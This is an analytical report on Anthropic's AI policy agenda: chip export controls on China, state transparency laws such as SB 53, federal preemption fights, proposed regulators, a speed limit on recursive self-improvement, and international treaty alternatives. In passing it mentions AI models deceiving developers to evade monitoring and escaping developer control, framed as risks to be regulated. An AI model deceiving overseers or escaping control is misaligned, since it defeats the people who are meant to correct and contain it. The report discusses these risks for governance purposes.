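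### One-sided and two-sided power

Amodei estimated in the DeepSeek essay that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have powerful AI, which he called a "bipolar" world. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while.

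Amodei prefers the unipolar world partly because he doubts that the bipolar one would stay balanced. China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build the weapons. In the unipolar world, the US and its allies might have the advantage instead, and he raises the possibility that recursive self-improvement could make it last.

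He thought smuggling would not defeat the controls because, although a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade, $10 billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may be difficult to move physically. He saw DeepSeek's stock of chips as evidence that enforcement was adapting. Some were H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the US government banned them in October 2023. Others were H20s, which Nvidia could still sell. Some were probably H100s, which the rules had always covered and which DeepSeek could only have obtained through smugglers. Nvidia, however, said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls.

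By May 2026 remote access to chips abroad had replaced smuggling as the main loophole. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not prevent this because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Smuggling had also grown. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, more than Amodei had thought easy to hide. Even so, the two channels together may provide far fewer chips than the millions he was worried about.

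### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes the argument most fully in the same paper. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year, depending on what American policymakers do now.

In the favourable scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap growing. When an American company releases a model with a large jump in ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. More countries want to join the American side, which enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. The United States also gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

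In the unfavourable version, policymakers leave the loopholes open or relax the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy, government and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. They can export older Chinese chips because China meets its own needs with American ones. The second-tier models they host are cheap and good enough, and give Beijing influence over the countries that depend on them.

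The unfavourable scenario closely resembles the present. Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and listed smuggling, distillation and foreign data centres as already happening. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China might overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models remain slightly behind. The paper is therefore mostly a warning about the present gap persisting while AI becomes far more powerful, which is alarming only to readers who accept that a lead of a few months is too small.

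Anthropic thinks the gap can widen because of America's advantage in compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip features, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study cited in the paper estimates that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

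Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding these methods takes compute, because researchers discover them by running experiments. A company with more chips can run more experiments and then apply what it learns to more hardware.

Anthropic and Amodei take Chinese companies' complaints about a chip shortage as evidence that the controls work, and the same companies' progress to within months of the frontier as evidence that the controls have loopholes. Both may be true, and Anthropic gives specific evidence for the loopholes, but this reasoning makes it hard to say what result would count against the policy. A clearer test would be whether Chinese companies fall further behind after a particular loophole closes.

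### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's requests began with chips. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* notes that Amodei argued for stronger controls in a January 2025 op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, before the DeepSeek essay. In that essay, Amodei wanted a ban on the H20 chip, which is less efficient for training models but better for running them.

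That April, Anthropic submitted comments on the "diffusion rule", a late Biden administration regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited chip exports to the middle one. Anthropic supported the rule, and asked the government to lower the limit on what middle-tier buyers could import without a licence and to spend more on enforcement. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Clark argued for strong controls before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, and Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee later that year.

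President Trump moved to loosen the controls in December 2025, when he said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In his essay the following month, Amodei opposed selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, a position Nvidia disagrees with. He compared the case for such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

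In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic added requests for larger enforcement budgets and for the measures on smuggling and foreign data centres that Amodei repeated in September. It also wanted tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including older deep ultraviolet machines and their servicing. In June Amodei called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, and urged allied democracies to consider similar measures. Allies matter because they are home to some key suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

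Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, needs separate measures because a company can do it without importing anything. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. It asked Congress to make clear that this is illegal, and asked the government to help American companies share information about the attacks. It also expects chip controls to help, since training on stolen outputs still takes a minimum amount of compute.

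The company has also limited its own sales. In September 2025 it stopped serving businesses more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where it does not offer its products, even if the business is based elsewhere.

Anthropic also wants the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI, including hardware, so that Chinese suppliers do not gain a foothold abroad. This is in tension with its other requests, and Amodei has mocked the slogan of spreading the American "tech stack" around the world. The two positions are consistent if he objects specifically to selling to China. In that case, Anthropic agrees with advocates of wide sales about most countries but disagrees about China, the country that matters most to its argument.

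### Spending the lead

Amodei has changed which benefits of a democratic lead he emphasizes. In 2024 he valued it mainly as a source of military strength and bargaining power, and he wanted the coalition to scale quickly. By January 2026 he was also arguing that if export controls held authoritarian countries back for a few years, democracies could "spend" that buffer on building powerful AI more carefully, though he still thought that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable. In September he applied the same reasoning to pacing, saying that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

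A country's lead shrinks by however many months it spends on caution. If American developers were 18 months ahead and used 12 of those months for safety work, they would finish 6 months ahead, which is about what Anthropic now considers too close. Amodei allows for this by saying that democracies must still beat the autocracies "comfortably". Anthropic's paper gives no figure for how large a margin would be enough, or for how much of a lead should go to safety work. In its favourable scenario, the lead grows in 2028, with no sign that anyone has used any of it for safety work.

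The conflict is sharper for recursive self-improvement, which the DeepSeek essay says might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The September 2026 plan treats it as the process that most needs a speed limit. A country that slows it for safety gives up some of the compounding that was supposed to make its lead last.

Anthropic also argues that a wide lead makes companies more careful. In a close race, according to the 2028 paper, developers on both sides feel pressure to release models before taking proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company adds that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique,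 compared with 8 percent for American models.

These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models reaching the frontier, but they provide little evidence about whether American companies would take more care if China fell further behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another for customers and researchers, and export controls don't reduce that pressure. An American company with a two-year lead over DeepSeek could still rush a release to beat an American rival. In his January essay, Amodei accepts that the controls can't settle this race, and he proposes handling it through industry standards and regulation, under a common legal framework for companies in democracies.

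## Anthropic's case for state and federal AI laws

Export controls don't stop American developers from racing one another, so Anthropic wants state and federal laws to restrain those developers. Until 2025 it asked mainly for disclosure. In June 2026 it proposed a regulator that could block the release of a model, and in November Amodei said the regulator should also be able to stop a company from training one.

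### Why disclosure came first

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it, and the regulator would have to know which tests to require. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says this knowledge was missing in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic believed that future models might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on their own, but it did not know exactly what form these risks would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce them. Detailed rules written then could have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

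Anthropic had already run into this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that tie its safeguards to the abilities of its models. Amodei says that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder for a legislature to revise than a company's own policy is for the company.

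Anthropic therefore settled on transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write precise rules.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, was more demanding. It would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. Amodei asked for changes in a public letter. After legislators made many of them, he wrote in a second public letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei later said that there was "a good idea at the heart of it" but that its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

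Disclosure was also more politically feasible. Amodei recalls that most policymakers and companies were hard to persuade of anything beyond a laissez-faire approach, and that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". The record in the states supports him. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that matched existing industry practice passed.

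These two explanations lead to different judgments of SB 1047. If too little was known about the risks, strict rules would have been a mistake in 2024 even with enough votes to pass them. If the obstacle was political, the same rules may have been a good idea that came too early. Amodei gives both explanations and doesn't say which mattered more.

Starting with disclosure also assumes that legislators will have time to act on the evidence before harm occurs. Amodei's own account makes this doubtful, because he writes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that the first government responses to the new risks are already at least a year behind the technology.

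### SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

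A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protecting its models from theft and responding to incidents. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from particular sources, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

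The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger, and they must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

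SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety and does not let anyone block a model. A company that made weak promises in its framework could comply with the law by keeping them.

In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) said it would rather have federal rules than "a patchwork of state regulations", but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It described the choice as governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Amodei liked the distinction between large and small companies, and told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

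McKay's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that many leading developers already published safety frameworks and reports on their models. The law's main effect on these developers is to make it harder to stop publishing them. Amodei had argued for a federal standard for the same reason, saying that companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

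Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped pass the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois, both of which he describes as transparency legislation. RAISE has the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53 but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the law firm DLA Piper's view that a House draft of June 2026 appeared to borrow from all three laws.

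### The moratorium and the fight over preemption

By the time Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Congress had come close to blocking state laws like it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, by a single vote. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, states that ignored the ban would lose access to $500 million in new federal broadband grants, and a state that accepted any of the new money risked losing its whole share of a $42.5 billion fund. The ban came with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

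In June, Amodei called the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports that he believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the states unable to act and the country without a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard, under which developers of powerful models would adopt testing policies and publish how they planned to reduce national security and other risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

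Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did more than 140 civil society groups. Its supporters cut it to five years and tried to exempt some laws, such as those on children's online safety. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Because the ban had so many opponents, it is hard to say how much Amodei's article contributed to its defeat.

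President Trump tried again in November 2025, asking Republicans to put a ban into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can sue, but a court would have to rule in its favour. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

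In March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed any new federal body to write AI rules, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May.

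The most serious proposals in Congress have come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the two introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

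On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would replace this ceiling on state requirements with a floor, so that states could demand more than federal law does but not less. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and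 11 in the Senate.

### Whether Anthropic opposes preemption itself

Anthropic has never objected to preemption as such. In 2025 it said it preferred federal rules, and Amodei's complaint about the moratorium was that nothing would replace the state laws. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state law only in the areas Congress has chosen to regulate, such as testing models for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

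Anthropic sets a high bar for a federal law that would override state laws. Its framework includes a way to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists published plans, incident reports and independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act, but no power to block deployment. If that account is complete, the original bill would have overridden state laws without meeting Anthropic's test.

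In November Amodei moved closer to the states' position. He now wants federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is similar to Trahan's floor. OpenAI published its own federal framework eight days before Anthropic's, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that OpenAI's framework specified preemption in much more detail than the methods for measuring risk.

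A floor would leave companies with some of the patchwork that Anthropic complained about in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This objection is stronger against general AI laws than against those Anthropic supports, which apply to a handful of very large companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah on the same panel, objected to even a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That argument should persuade anyone who accepts Amodei's timelines.

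### The June 2026 framework

By June 2026 Amodei thought the wait for evidence was over. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow, and possibly risks from models acting on their own. He now compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made, and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

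Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that meets two tests:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that draft legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress would define the frontier at 1 percent of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP that today's frontier models take. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 would have passed the threshold in 2023. But the published framework's financial test exempts small companies whatever they train, so the low compute threshold mainly affects rich companies with modest models. It also allows for the possibility that dangerous models will need less compute to train, which Anthropic expects may eventually require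 a threshold based on abilities.

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include the theft of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

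Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own view of whether the developer had judged the risks correctly. Because companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluations.

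Anthropic is least definite about enforcement. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it offers a range of options and allows governments to start with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

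These powers are weaker than the FAA's. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Under Anthropic's main option, a developer could release a model without the AI agency's approval, and the agency would step in after finding a violation. To prevent abuse, Anthropic also suggests requiring the agency to go to court for each penalty, or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If it were barred, a decision to block a model would depend heavily on evaluators' findings, so their independence would matter more than any other part of the scheme.

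### The five principles of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks for considerably more. He wants legislation to follow five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers must assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test the models. The government can block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable, but must follow a defined procedure.
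3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, who may come from the government or from licensed private organisations. Amodei's model is bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency can extend the wait, and there would probably be exceptions for safety work.
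5. **Pacing.** An agency sets levels of ability and the safeguards that each level requires. It can block the training or use of any model that reaches a level without those safeguards.

The largest change from June is that the rules now apply before release. While a model is still inside the company, it can be stolen or escape its developer's control, and the company can use it to build its successor. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, as Amodei now believes, a regulator that waits until a product goes on sale may act too late.

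The second principle lets the government block a model if an official finds that it poses an unacceptable risk. The fifth lets the government block a very capable model with inadequate safeguards, even if nobody has shown an imminent danger. The fifth principle therefore comes close to the licensing that Anthropic avoided in 2023 and 2024, and has the same weakness, since someone must decide in advance which abilities and safeguards matter. Amodei would leave these decisions to an agency, and names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models. An agency can update its requirements more easily than Congress can amend a law, but it would still need good tests.

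Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on compute. A cap would be easier to check, because it depends on counting chips, but it would hold back a careful developer as much as a careless one. Under his plan, a developer could move faster by improving its safeguards.

Anthropic has started to apply some of the principles itself. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The trial is at most a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants in law. This fits his argument for legislation, since a company that waits 90 days alone falls behind competitors that do not. Amodei made a similar argument about the voluntary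 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. He welcomed it but said that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

Some critics think the principles are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and that Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei still opposes a halt.

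Parts of his programme may reach Congress soon. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. But an audit requirement is much weaker than a compulsory wait, and even this bill would need President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Anthropic has committed money to its domestic policy agenda. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job losses, without giving an amount. He makes no similar promise for international institutions in his essay.

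### Developers outside the United States

American AI laws can reach a foreign company that does business in the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to others "in interstate or foreign commerce", wherever the developer is based. SB 53 defines developers by the models they train and the revenue they earn. A Chinese company that passed the thresholds and sold its model to American customers could therefore have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. If Amodei's proposed law used similar definitions, Hot Air's claim that it "would bind American labs only" is too strong.

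In practice the claim is mostly right. Regulators can fine a company with American offices or customers, or exclude it from the market. They have much less power over a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Americans can then run the model without dealing with the developer again, and regulators cannot recall the copies. Hot Air notes that Chinese developers released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, and that one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

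The thresholds would also miss some foreign models. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so V3 would have fallen below both Anthropic's threshold and California's. Later Chinese models may well be larger, but a developer that uses compute efficiently can stay under a compute limit for longer.

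Amodei's newest proposals are the hardest to apply abroad, because they concern what happens inside a company. No American agency can place evaluators in a Beijing laboratory or make it wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research. This speed limit would therefore slow only developers within reach of American law. They would lose less than the full wait, since their researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. But in May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and if new models speed up research as much as Amodei expects, repeated waits could noticeably shorten that lead.

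Amodei relies on the lead from export controls to make this feasible. For friendly countries, he instead proposes in the June essay that members of the democratic coalition adopt compatible versions of the same safety rules, so that companies face similar requirements in each country and regulators can learn from one another. Each government would still enforce the rules on its own territory, and countries outside the coalition would have no obligation to adopt them, so it remains unclear whether such laws can substitute for an international agency.

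## The case for an international institution

Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the main weakness of Anthropic's programme is the limited reach of a coalition's rules. He thinks a coalition of democracies couldn't see enough of the places where the risks arise, and that countries outside it would have little reason to accept its rules. Writing for the Toda Peace Institute, he welcomes Amodei's proposals for American law but finds the international half of the June plan unconvincing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI safety, objects to the race itself. His argument counts against Amodei's entente, but it may not require an international institution.

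### Risks outside the coalition

If terrorists used a frontier model to design a pathogen, the disease could reach any country, whatever its government's alliances. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could cross borders just as easily. Ryan concludes that global risks need global governance, as much for effectiveness as for fairness. In Amodei's June essay, by contrast, the coalition starts as a closed group, and universal participation is a distant hope.

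Anthropic could reply that these dangers threaten everyone but begin in only a few places. A rule about frontier models has to bind the companies that can build them. Most of these companies are within reach of American law, and export controls can hold back the others without their governments' consent. Amodei has also gone beyond the coalition on the danger Ryan mentions first, by later asking the Security Council for a ban on AI-made biological weapons.

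This reply is more convincing for the newest models than for older ones. As training gets cheaper, developers in countries that don't require testing could build models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous.

Ryan also raises an objection to his own view, one he says Amodei overlooked. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early. The failure should also concern Amodei, because his first candidate for a worldwide agreement is in the same field. The United States is a democracy, so excluding autocracies would not have solved the problem.

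### Who writes the rules

Ryan's second argument is that a government has less reason to obey a rule it had no part in writing, and less reason to let foreigners check whether it does. He notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might hand out. Yet many of them are especially exposed to the dangers Amodei describes, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak defences against hackers, or their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan adds that democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they exclude the people those rules affect.

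Amodei could answer that no country would have to join his coalition, and that its benefits would attract even those that had no part in writing its rules. The NPT, which is also unequal, offers some support for this. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest promise not to acquire any, yet it has 191 parties.

But the United States and the Soviet Union both negotiated the NPT, in a UN committee of 18 nations, and Ryan argues that the nuclear institutions included rivals as well as friends. In Amodei's coalition, the democracies would set the terms first and admit other countries later. A poor country might accept those terms to get chips, but China probably wouldn't, since Amodei's stated aim is to stay ahead of it.

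Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly opens a process on how to verify rules for frontier AI, before the next major jump in ability.
- The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Negotiators use the experience of arms control to design checks that work between rivals.
- A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition gets the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

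The last step is by far the most ambitious, but Ryan doesn't say how the body would vote or what it could do if the United States or China ignored its decision. Amodei would have good reason to ask about enforcement, since the IAEA depends on the Security Council and so has the same problem.

### Racing towards a system nobody can control

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, two days after Amodei proposed the entente. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either reaches the finish. He argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He says much of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say bad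 things but does little to shape its goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely this is. If *p* is the chance that the first such system escapes control, whoever builds it, and *B* is the benefit of a democracy winning instead of an autocracy, the expected benefit of winning is (1 − *p*) × *B*, because winning helps only if the system stays under control. If *p* is close to 1, as Tegmark fears, the expected benefit is almost nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Even if loss of control accounted for all of that risk,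 the expected benefit would still be at least three-quarters of *B*.

But racing can increase *p*, because developers in a hurry take less care. If the race raised *p* from 10 to 25 percent, the democracies would be adding 15 percentage points to everyone's risk of disaster in exchange for a better chance of winning. Amodei has moved closer to Tegmark's view on this point, as he now wants to use part of the lead to proceed cautiously.

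He can still object that a country that stops alone gains little. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Tegmark thinks the United States and China each have their own reason to hold off on AGI, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. He would let companies develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, as fast as they like within national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developer could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He points out that regulators already demand such figures elsewhere, including a jet engine failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Once both countries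 had adopted standards, they would have an incentive to harmonise them and to press other countries to do the same.

Tegmark's plan therefore begins with national law, as Anthropic's does, and he and Amodei both use aviation as a model. Tegmark's plan is stricter because it bans AGI until someone proves it safe, while Amodei's regulator would let development continue with adequate safeguards. Tegmark also relies on the US and Chinese governments reaching the same conclusion separately. A government might not stop if it thought *p* was low or suspected the other of secretly continuing. Fear of secret projects is the main reason others want a treaty with inspectors.

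### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have drafted such a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, and they expect this could take decades. Existing AI would stay in use.

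The treaty has two main bodies. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy and can act only by consensus. It appoints a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, coordinates inspections and keeps a list of permitted training methods. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

What a developer may do depends on how much compute the training takes:

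- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** developers can train without approval or oversight.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the government reports the training run in advance, with all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer can use only methods on the permitted list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the treaty bans the run, although the Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

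Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the compute the treaty would allow, so it would have been banned. Anthropic's proposed American law would start to apply at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. Like Amodei, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want a safety margin in case training methods improve.

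To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Large means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold follows from the compute limits, because under realistic but favourable conditions 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could train a minor model but would struggle to carry out a banned run. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but isn't an NPT member, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

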